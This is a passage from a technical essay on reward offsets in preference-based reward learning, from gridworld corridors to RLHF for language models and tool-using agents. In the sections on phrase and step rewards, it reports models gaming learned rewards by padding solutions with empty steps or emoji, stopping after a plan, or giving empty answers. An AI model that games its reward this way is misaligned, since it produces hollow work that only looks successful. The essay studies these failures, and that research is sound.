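| 2 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 2% |

With an offset of 2, the best policy is to wait forever, for a return of 10. Entering the goal earns only 6, so it becomes the worse choice. If 80% of people prefer entering, the program can rule this offset out. The partial-return model predicts 99.3% in all three rows.

A short calculation shows why the offset no longer cancels. When chance plays no part and there is no discounting, the regret of a segment equals

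V*(first state) − partial return − V*(last state).

An offset of c adds c to each of these terms for every step that it covers. As long as the direct route remains the best policy, the result is

regret with the offset = regret without it − c × delay,

where the delay is the number of steps by which the segment postpones the end of the episode. A wait postpones it by one step, so its regret is 1 − c. Jumping into the pit from cell 1 brings the end forward by two steps, so its regret is 12 + 2c. The offset therefore affects a comparison whenever the two segments postpone the end by different amounts. With a fixed horizon, no segment can postpone the end, so the offset cancels, but there it also does no harm.

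### The proof

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model identifies the set of best policies for any segment length, assuming that people answer according to the model and give unlimited answers about every possible pair of segments.

A segment has zero regret if every action in it is optimal, and positive regret otherwise. Given two segments, people prefer the one with lower regret more than half the time, so their answers rank all the segments, with the zero-regret ones at the top. Because the data include every possible segment, the zero-regret segments together contain every optimal action in every state. A policy that takes only these actions is optimal.

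A reward function that fits the answers perfectly must rank segments in the same order, so it also has the same top segments and the same best policies. An offset that makes a different action best changes which segments rank highest, so the reward function no longer fits the answers. This is why the regret model could score 0.999 on the delivery-van answers without any early-terminating segments, while the partial-return model scored −12.7.

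The proof does not require logistic noise, so it holds even if people always choose the segment with less regret. It also holds when the discount factor is unknown, which cannot be inferred from single-step segments under the partial-return model.

However, the proof guarantees the right policies only in the task that people judged. In the undiscounted three-cell corridor, for example, an offset of −2 would not change how people who never make mistakes judge single steps. Moving right would still be best, followed by waiting, stepping left and jumping into the pit. But an agent that used the rewards with that offset in the 10-cell corridor would jump into the pit.

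### Adding future value to the partial return

The offset can also affect a preference model that isn't defined in terms of decisions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes a change-in-expected-return model, which scores a segment by its partial return plus V* of its last state minus V* of its first. In deterministic environments, this score equals the negative of the segment's regret, so this model and the regret model make the same predictions.

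The future value can be an estimate of what the current policy will earn, as in SP3O, rather than what perfect play would earn. Suppose a viewer sees the agent wait in cell 3 and expects it to enter the goal on the next step. Without discounting, entering at once is better than waiting by 1 − c. If the viewer expects nine more waits first, the difference is 10(1 − c). The offset affects both differences, but recovering it requires knowing what the viewer expects.

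Judging outcomes and judging decisions can produce different rankings when outcomes depend on chance. Knox and colleagues give an example in which an agent can take a safe reward of 0 or gamble, with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. Gambling is the right decision if the prize is 11 and the wrong one if it is 9. With either prize, people who judge outcomes without noise rank the win first, the safe choice second and the loss third. People who judge decisions prefer even a lost gamble to the safe choice when the prize is 11. The proof therefore requires the version of regret that ignores luck.

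### Do people judge this way?

Knox and colleagues tested the regret and partial-return models on the 1,812 human answers about the delivery van, using the game's true rewards and fitting only a scale factor. The average loss on held-out answers was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the partial-return model, compared with 0.69 for a model that always predicts an even split. The regret model therefore typically gave the recorded answer a probability of about 57%, and the partial-return model about 54%.

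The gap is modest, and both models leave much unexplained. Even a perfect model could not reach zero loss, because each tie adds at least 0.69 under any model. Better evidence comes from groups of pairs whose partial returns differed by the same amount. Within these groups, people still tended to prefer the segment that left the van in a better position relative to where it started. The correlations were at least 0.3, so people were not judging by summed reward alone.

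The regret model also needed fewer answers. When the researchers split the data into sets of 18 to 91 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model. With about 180 answers or more, both always succeeded. The sets included the early-terminating segments that the partial-return model depends on.

In 2025, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested whether people's answers can be brought closer to a chosen preference model. The participants again knew the rewards of a delivery game. Some saw each segment's regret, some saw its partial return, and a control group saw neither. Seeing either number moved people's answers significantly towards the matching model, although nobody had told them to use it. In practice, a designer couldn't display these numbers, because calculating them requires the reward function that the program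 is trying to learn.

Another experiment instead trained people to calculate either regret or partial return, with 10 participants in each group. They then judged 50 pairs without seeing the numbers. Both kinds of training worked in the same game. The regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often with the regret-trained group's answers than with the control group's. The partial-return model did comparatively poorly with the answers of the group trained to calculate partial return.

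The result changed when people learned the method in the delivery game and then judged a different game, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. Training in partial return still affected their answers, but training in regret had no significant effect. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. Participants trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the method.

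This is a practical obstacle because a real project would have to train people on a task with known rewards and then ask them about a task whose rewards are unknown. It also means that the easier judging method to teach is the one that doesn't reveal the constant.

### What if people are wrong about the best decision?

The regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less true of people with less expertise, and point out that learning from demonstrations makes a similar assumption. They chose a delivery task in which bad moves are easy to spot but the best move is usually hard to find, so their human data already include some violations of the assumption.

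People's mistakes about how the task works may be harder to deal with than careless answers, because they all bias the feedback in the same direction. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, report that people's feedback reflects their beliefs about how an environment behaves as well as what they want. If those beliefs are wrong, standard methods can treat them as preferences.

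Such a mistake could produce a wrong offset. In the 16-cell corridor, jumping into the pit from cell 1 is slightly better than walking to the goal. A viewer who wants the same thing as the designer but wrongly thinks the goal is only three steps away would judge the jump to be a blunder with a regret of 12. A program given the corridor's true length could fit that judgement with a lower reward for the pit or with an offset of 0.87, and with that offset the agent would walk.

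The regret model can also give the wrong constant if people do add up rewards. Someone who adds them up considers waiting in cell 1 as good as moving right, because each earns −1. Under the regret model without discounting, this tie implies an offset of 1, at which delay no longer lowers the total reward. In cell 3, the same person prefers entering to waiting by 5, which implies an offset of −4. A program that assumes regret would have to compromise between these two offsets.

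### Computing regret while the reward changes

Fitting the partial-return model requires only sums, but calculating regret requires the best possible return under an estimate of the rewards that changes at every update. Solving the whole task again each time would be very slow.

Knox and colleagues avoid this by preparing a set of policies in advance. For each policy and state, the program calculates how much of each kind of step to expect, with discounting if there is any. From cell 3 with γ = 0.9, one policy leads to one goal and another to the equivalent of 10 waits. If the current guess is −1 for a wait and 4 for the goal, these policies return −10 and 4. If the guess is 1 and 6, they return 10 and 6. The highest return in the set serves as the estimate of V*. (The program actually uses a weighted average that favours the highest, which makes the loss easier to minimise.)

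The estimate of the best return is accurate only if the set includes a policy that is close to optimal. If the set contained only the policy of entering the goal, the program would estimate the best return as 6 when the true value was 10. It would then predict that 40% of people prefer entering to waiting, when the exact model predicts 2%. The error would still be visible in the answers, but much less clearly. In their experiments, Knox and colleagues built the set from the best policies for a number of randomly generated reward functions.

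In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues call this approach brittle. It relies on a reward function that changes, and it has worked only in simple grids where the reward is either a weighted sum of known features or a table of separate values. Their alternative learns a policy directly, without calculating a reward or a best return.

They assume that the best policy is slightly random, so that it takes better actions more often but not always. For such a policy,

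A*(s, a) = α × log π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s and α controls the randomness. The program replaces each advantage in the regret model with this expression and adjusts the action probabilities until they fit people's answers.

This also removes the free constant. Suppose the policy in cell 3 moves right with probability 0.7, waits with probability 0.2 and moves left with probability 0.1. Adding 0.5 to the logarithm of each probability would multiply all three by about 1.65, so they would add up to about 1.65. The program cannot make that change because probabilities have to add up to 1.

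On six simulated robot-arm tasks, the method matched earlier methods that fit a reward and then train on it, ran 1.6 times as fast and needed a quarter of the parameters. But a computer supplied the answers, using an already successful agent to estimate regret, and every recorded episode lasted 250 steps. The experiments therefore don't test whether people's judgements would teach an agent when to finish. With limited data, many policies fit the answers equally well, so Hejna and colleagues add a term to the loss that favours the recorded actions.

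### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Most programs still assume partial return. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox and colleagues ask what such a program learns if people actually judge by regret. Both models have the same form,

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(sum of g over A − sum of g over B),

where g is the reward in the partial-return model and the optimal advantage in the regret model. The fitting procedure looks for whatever g explains the answers. If people judge by regret, the program learns an approximation of the advantage, even though its programmer calls the result a reward.

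What happens next depends on how the agent uses g. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest g in its current state. A planning agent treats g as a reward and maximises its sum over the episode, as reinforcement learning normally does. These are the values in cell 3 without discounting:

| Action | Exact advantage | Advantage with 2 added |
|---|---|---|
| Move right, into the goal | 0 | 2 |
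| Wait | −1 | 1 |
| Move left | −2 | 0 |

The greedy agent enters the goal whether or not 2 is added to the advantage, because a constant doesn't change which action has the highest value. The planning agent also enters when it uses the exact advantage, since any other action lowers its total below 0. With 2 added, it earns 1 each time it waits, so it waits forever.

The regret model therefore doesn't remove the problem if the program adopts it only by accident. Equal-length comparisons still leave the constant in g undetermined, as they did when g was a reward. The limits on the offset are also the same, because the exact advantage is the true reward plus potential-based shaping, with V* as the potential. The planning agent waits if the offset is above 1 and jumps into the pit if it is below −6.

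One benefit of using the advantage as a reward is that the agent learns at once how much reward an action will lose in the long run. In 100 generated grids, a standard learning algorithm learned faster from the fitted advantage than from the true rewards, though each fit used 100,000 error-free comparisons, far more than people could provide. Knox and colleagues suggest that this benefit helps explain why programs that assume people judge by partial return often work well, even though the assumption describes people poorly.

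Acting greedily is simpler and avoids the constant, but it is safe only if people judge by regret. If they judge by summed reward, g in cell 1 is −1 for both moving right and waiting. A greedy agent would then have no reason to prefer either action, while a planning agent with the right constant would head for the goal.

### Loops that pay

Small errors in a fitted advantage can also mislead the planning agent, because a loop back to the same state with a positive total keeps it from ever finishing, while negative totals for every loop make it finish whenever it can. Knox and colleagues use this to predict whether the planning agent or the greedy agent will do better when the two perform differently:

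| Learned values | Finishing is best | Carrying on forever is best |
|---|---|---|
| Some loop has a positive total | Greedy agent | Planning agent |
| Every loop has a negative total | Planning agent | Greedy agent |

(The preprint's own table lists the two agents the other way round, which contradicts the explanation in its text.)

The 1,080 runs that tested this prediction used 90 grids of at most 10 cells. Finishing was best in 60 of the grids and carrying on forever in the other 30. For each grid, a computer used regret to generate 10, 100 or 1,000 preferences between segments of one or two steps, with or without noise. The prediction was right in 73 of the 75 runs in which the agents performed differently. In the other two, both agents did nearly as well as possible and their scores differed by less than 0.1.

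This is good evidence for the explanation, though the researchers arrived at it by studying 90 small grids, apparently the same ones. The explanation is less useful for predicting the problem in advance. Knox and colleagues say that nobody yet knows what determines the total of the best loop in a fitted function, so a designer can't assume it will have the right sign.

One fix is to subtract the highest value in each state from all the values in that state, so that the best action always gets 0. With this change, the two agents performed identically in all 90 grids. But Knox and colleagues advise against it, because it can change the best policy if people judge by summed reward. In the corridor, every ordinary step in cells 1 and 2 would get a reward of 0, so the agent could wait there without penalty.

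The preprint's preferred approach is to add resting steps after termination, which works whether people judge decisions or summed reward and brings the value of each state's best action closer to 0. The preprint is inconsistent about which agent benefited. A figure caption says the greedy agent improved significantly, but the main text reports no noticeable effect on it, and an appendix says the planning agent performed poorly without resting steps. The main text is more plausible, since a constant can't affect the greedy agent's choices.

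In slides for a 2024 conference, Knox and colleagues call the use of resting steps an "ameliorative tactic" and still advise against using a learned advantage as a reward.

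## Does the constant matter when the behaviour is text?

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and stops by producing a special end token. If each token counts as a step, an answer is an episode whose length the model controls, as in the corridor. But in the most common kind of training, a constant reward offset does no harm.

### One score per answer

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons. The researchers used the usual logistic formula to fit a reward model to these comparisons. The reward model assigned a single number to a prompt and a whole answer. During training, the language model received this number once per answer, and then the episode ended.

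For the purposes of the offset, every episode is a single step consisting of the whole answer. An offset of c therefore adds c to every answer, whether it has 10 tokens or 1,000. If a short answer scores 1.2 and a long one 0.7, an offset of 3 changes the scores to 4.2 and 3.7, and the short answer still scores 0.5 higher.

Training also includes a penalty on each token for drifting from the original model. The total penalty can vary with length, but it depends only on the probabilities that the two language models give to the tokens, so the offset doesn't affect it.

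Ouyang and colleagues note that their loss is "invariant to shifts in reward", and they shift the scores so that answers written by the contractors average 0. A similar shift could make the corridor agent wait forever, but here it doesn't change which answer is best.

A separate constant for each prompt cancels too, because people compare answers to the same prompt and the model can't choose its prompt. *Direct preference optimisation*, which trains a policy without a separate reward model, relies on this. The reward formula in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) contains a term that takes a lot of computation to calculate, but it cancels in the comparison because it depends only on the prompt.

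Models trained this way can still become long-winded if people tend to choose longer answers, because the reward model then learns to score longer answers higher. This is a difference between answers, so comparisons reveal it and changing the constant doesn't remove it.

### A fixed penalty for unfinished answers

Some answers never reach an end token because the program cuts them off at a maximum length. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced an OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts. They trained their reward model only on its output at the end token, so its output for an unfinished summary has no defined meaning, and they gave such summaries a fixed reward of −1 instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also recommends scoring only at the end token and penalising answers that run too long.

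The offset now matters, because it changes the scores of finished summaries but not the −1. For example:

| Summary | Score | Score with 3 added | Score with 3 subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and finished | 1.5 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| Poor but finished | −0.5 | 2.5 | −3.5 |
| Unfinished | −1 | −1 | −1 |

All three columns fit people's comparisons of finished summaries equally well. But with 3 subtracted, the model gets the highest reward by writing until the program cuts it off.

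Adding 3 can also change the best behaviour, by making the model too cautious. Suppose a detailed summary scores 1.5 if it finishes but has a 20% chance of running out of space, which scores −1, while a brief summary always finishes and scores 0.9. The detailed summary is the better choice, with an expected reward of 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 1. If 3 is added to the score of finished summaries only, the detailed summary's expected reward is 3.4 and the brief one's is 3.9. The brief summary becomes the better choice once the offset exceeds 0.5.

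Huang and colleagues normalise the scores so that human-written reference summaries average 0. The penalty for not finishing is then one point below the score of an average reference summary. Without normalisation, the penalty's severity would depend heavily on the random seed. Across four seeds, the 2.8-billion-parameter reward models gave the validation summaries an average score of 0.93 (apparently before normalisation), with a standard deviation of 2.39 between seeds. A model one standard deviation below that average would give a typical summary about −1.5, which is worse than the penalty.

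Normalising the average score over all posts doesn't fix the level for each post. In one example, the reference summary scored −1.66 and a finished summary from the model before reinforcement learning scored −3.42, so both would have scored below the fixed penalty for an unfinished summary. Comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined for each post, and a fixed penalty makes those constants matter as well.

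The penalty still worked in this project. After training, the model wrote a summary of the same post that scored 2.87, and the researchers report that their trained models always learned to finish. A program could avoid depending on the constant by setting the penalty a fixed distance below the scores of finished answers to the same prompt.

An offset can also enter after the reward model has scored the text. In an optional step, Huang and colleagues subtract the mean of the token rewards, divide by their standard deviation and add the mean back. Suppose a 30-token summary earns 3 at its end token and 0 everywhere else. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation 0.54, so each ordinary token now carries a penalty of 0.09 and the end token earns 5.5. Models trained with this step wrote shorter summaries, and the penalty may be part of the reason, although the researchers did not test this explanation.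 If the summary had earned −3, the same step would have given each ordinary token a small positive reward.

### Rewards for phrases

A single score doesn't show which part of an answer was good, so some researchers give separate rewards to tokens, phrases or sentences. If the program adds these rewards up, a constant offset in each one favours longer or shorter answers, just as it does with episodes.

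In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) learned a reward for each phrase from people's preferences between whole answers. They started a new phrase wherever the next token was hard to predict. They fitted the rewards by comparing the two answers' average phrase rewards, but trained the language model on the sum of the phrase rewards.

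If the preference model compares answers by their average reward per phrase but training uses the total, adding a constant to every phrase's reward can change which answer training favours without changing the predicted preferences. Suppose answer A has four phrases worth 0.5 each and answer B has eight worth 0.4 each. A has the higher average, so the fitted model predicts that people prefer it. But B has the higher total, 3.2 compared with 2, so training favours B. If we subtract 0.4 from every phrase, the predictions stay the same, but A now has the higher total, 0.4 compared with 0. Training switches from B to A when the offset falls below −0.3.

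Yin and colleagues tried several ways of normalising the phrase rewards. The table shows results for Phi3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, on a benchmark of 805 prompts. Another language model judged the answers, and the win rate includes a correction for length.

| Reward used in training | Average length in characters | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 1,473 | 18.9% |
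| One score per answer | 2,164 | 27.1% |
| Phrase rewards, not normalised | 2,446 | 19.6% |
| Phrase rewards, normalised with one overall mean | 2,420 | 17.3% |
| Phrase rewards, normalised by position in the answer | 2,257 | 31.1% |
| Answer-level reward model applied to each phrase | 691 | 14.4% |

Yin and colleagues explain that opening phrases such as greetings tend to get low rewards. Subtracting one overall mean makes these rewards clearly negative, which discourages polite openings. Their preferred method instead subtracts the mean for phrases at about the same relative position in an answer. An answer made of typical phrases then earns roughly 0 at any length, which amounts to assuming that another typical phrase is worth nothing. The experiment doesn't isolate the constant's effect, though, because the normalisation also rescales the rewards by different amounts at different positions.

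In the last row, a reward model that had learned to score complete answers was used to score every phrase, and the answers shrank to less than half their original length. Huang and colleagues found that such models almost always give negative scores before the end token. Adding up scores like these would penalise every extra phrase, which probably explains the short answers.

The way the program spread a phrase's reward over its tokens also affected length. Answers averaged 2,257 characters when the program split the reward evenly, and 1,795 when it gave every token the full reward. Giving every token the full reward multiplies the phrase's total reward, including any offset, by the number of tokens in the phrase. But when the program gave the reward to one token and 0 to the rest, answers averaged 2,666 characters, even though the total was the same as with an even split. The total reward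 therefore can't explain all of the differences in length.

### Rewards for reasoning steps

When a language model solves a mathematical problem, a process reward model can score each step of its reasoning. These models usually learn from labels that mark individual steps as correct or incorrect, rather than from preferences. The labels determine the level of the scores, so the constant is not arbitrary, but labelling a step correct does not mean that another step is worth having.

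Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, show what can go wrong. They labelled steps automatically by having a language model complete each partial solution eight times, and counted a step as correct if at least one completion reached the right answer. The reward model trained on these labels scored each step between 0 and 1, and they added these scores to a reward of 5 for a correct final answer.

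Six extra steps scoring 0.9 each were therefore worth more than solving the problem. The language model learned to pad its solutions with short, empty steps, some just a single word or an emoji. In one example, the scores fell from 0.98 for the first step to between 0.1 and 0.2 for the nonsense at the end, but all were positive, and the total reached 146.

The researchers compared several rewards by the share of problems that Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, solved on the MATH benchmark:

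| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% |
| Correct final answer only | 30.6% |
| Plus step scores | 11.2% |
| Plus normalised step scores, early in training | 29.7% |
| Plus normalised step scores, later in training | 12.4% |
| Plus step scores, capped at zero | 30.3% |
| Plus differences between neighbouring scores | 30.7% |
| Plus both capping and differences | 31.4% |

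Capping means subtracting a threshold from each score and replacing any positive result with 0. With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 earns 0 and one that scores 0.2 earns −0.7, so padding can't raise the total.

The other remedy rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The program ignores the last step's score, because the reward for the final answer already covers it. If five steps score 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, the rewards are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.94 and 0. They add up to 0.98, the score of the first step, and would do so however many steps followed, so adding an offset c to every score would raise the total by only c.

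Subtracting a fixed amount per step without a cap was less reliable. Gao and colleagues padded solutions by hand, for instance by repeating a middle step, and found that the padded versions could still earn higher returns than the originals under this penalty. This happens when the added steps earn more reward than the penalty subtracts.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used step labels from people. Its reward model could give negative scores, but language models trained on the sum of the scores still learned to plan without solving anything. In one example, a language model spent three steps planning how to rotate a complex number and six steps carrying out the plan, with mistakes. The planning steps earned 2.71 in total and the other six −0.17, so the model would have earned more by stopping after the plan.

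Cheng and colleagues propose using the lowest step score instead of the sum. An offset then adds c once to every answer, however many steps it has, so it cancels when answers are compared. Their program actually uses a weighted average that strongly favours the lowest scores, but the offset still cancels because the weights add up to 1 and don't change when all the scores shift together.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on the sum collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. Training on the minimum raised the average to 49.3 with step scores alone, and to 53.3 when a tenth of the problems also had a reward for the correct answer.

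Taking the minimum of the step scores favours short answers, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. After about 270 updates on step scores alone, the model began to give answers such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which processes text from left to right and so scores each step without information about whether more will follow. Adding a reward for correct answers prevented these empty responses.

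The researchers also found that the training algorithm itself introduced an offset. Many algorithms subtract a baseline, such as the average reward of other answers, to show which answers did better than usual. When the program subtracted the average step reward at every step, answers with more steps had more subtracted in total, and the model ended up putting its whole solution into one very long step. The researchers fixed this by dividing the baseline by the maximum answer length, which is the same for every answer.

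### How each rule treats an extra step

Suppose a correct solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. The table shows what happens if the model adds a step before the last one, either a useless step that scores 0.95 or a doubtful one that scores 0.6. The final answer stays correct, and capping uses a threshold of 0.8.

| Rule | Three steps | With the useless step | With the doubtful step | Does an offset on every score cancel? |
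|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.4 | 3.35 | 3.0 | No |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Minimum | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Capped at zero, then summed | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | Only if the threshold moves too |
| Final answer only | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Averaging the step scores treats length as having no value of its own, but the model can still gain by adding steps that score above its average. With the minimum or a cap, an extra step can't raise the score, so if every step risks lowering it, the model should take as few as possible. Scoring only the final answer gives every route to a correct answer the same score, even if one takes a hundred times as long.

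### Conversations and agents

In a conversation, the number of turns can vary as well as the length of each reply. Knox and colleagues point out that InstructGPT and similar chat models were trained as though each reply were a separate task, with no weight on later turns, and criticise this choice as unexplained. It would make sense if people's preferences reflected how good a decision each reply was, as in the regret model. Training this way keeps the constant harmless, because the program never adds up scores from different turns.

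If a program did add up the scores of replies in a conversation, the convention of giving the contractors' answers an average score of 0 could do harm. Suppose a model can solve a user's problem in one reply that scores 2 or in three replies that score 1 each. The longer conversation has the higher total, 3 to 2. If we subtract 1 from every score, the single reply has the higher total, 1 to 0. Both versions fit comparisons between single replies equally well. Constants for individual prompts would matter too, because each reply influences what the user writes next.

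Agents that use tools raise the same problem. They alternate between taking actions, such as searching the web, and reading the results, until they give a final answer. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) adapts direct preference optimisation to these tasks. The term that depended only on the prompt in the single-turn case now appears at every turn and depends on what has happened so far, so it doesn't cancel. Shi and colleagues change the training objective to make the term the same in every state, then normalise for length so that it cancels between runs with different numbers of turns.

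Many methods from 2026 still combine rewards from separate turns. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which scores the steps of data-analysis agents, calls the sum and the mean the typical choices. *A²TGPO* (2026) adds up the rewards of all later turns, notes that the size of the total varies with the number of turns, and rescales it. Rescaling can even out the sizes but can't correct a wrong sign.

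*TRACE* (2026) rewards each turn with the change in the estimated value of the agent's situation, much like the differences that Gao and colleagues used. The changes add up to the last value minus the first, so extra turns add nothing to the total and a constant added to every estimate cancels. This holds exactly only for the part of the reward that covers one turn ahead. Another part covers more turns, to pass credit back to earlier ones, and lacks this guarantee.

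The simplest option is to give a single reward at the end of the run and 0 for every earlier token, as in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). *AttnSR* (2026) keeps the final reward but adds positive or negative rewards for earlier steps.

Even when the only reward comes at the end of a run, the rest of the algorithm can make length matter. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyses programs that calculate the baseline by averaging over turns instead of runs. Suppose half of an agent's runs succeed, with a reward of 1, and half fail, with a reward of 0. If successful runs take 5 turns and failed ones take 15, the average is 0.5 over runs but 0.25 over turns. After normalisation, a success counts as +1.73 instead of +1, and a failure as −0.58 instead of −1. Long failures therefore reduce their own penalty by lowering the baseline.

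Discounting can also penalise extra turns. *ProCredit* (2026) calls this a "length tax": with a discount factor of 0.95, each added turn reduces the value of all later rewards by 5%, whatever happens in that turn. If the remaining rewards are negative, discounting favours extra turns instead, because delay reduces their magnitude.

*SearchArt* (2026) uses a hand-designed efficiency reward, which is highest when the search agent's number of turns falls within a chosen range and lower when the agent stops too early or goes on too long. This makes the assumption about length easy to inspect, but one range may not suit every question. *ProCredit* reports that medium and hard tasks need more turns, and that removing those turns lowers the success rate.
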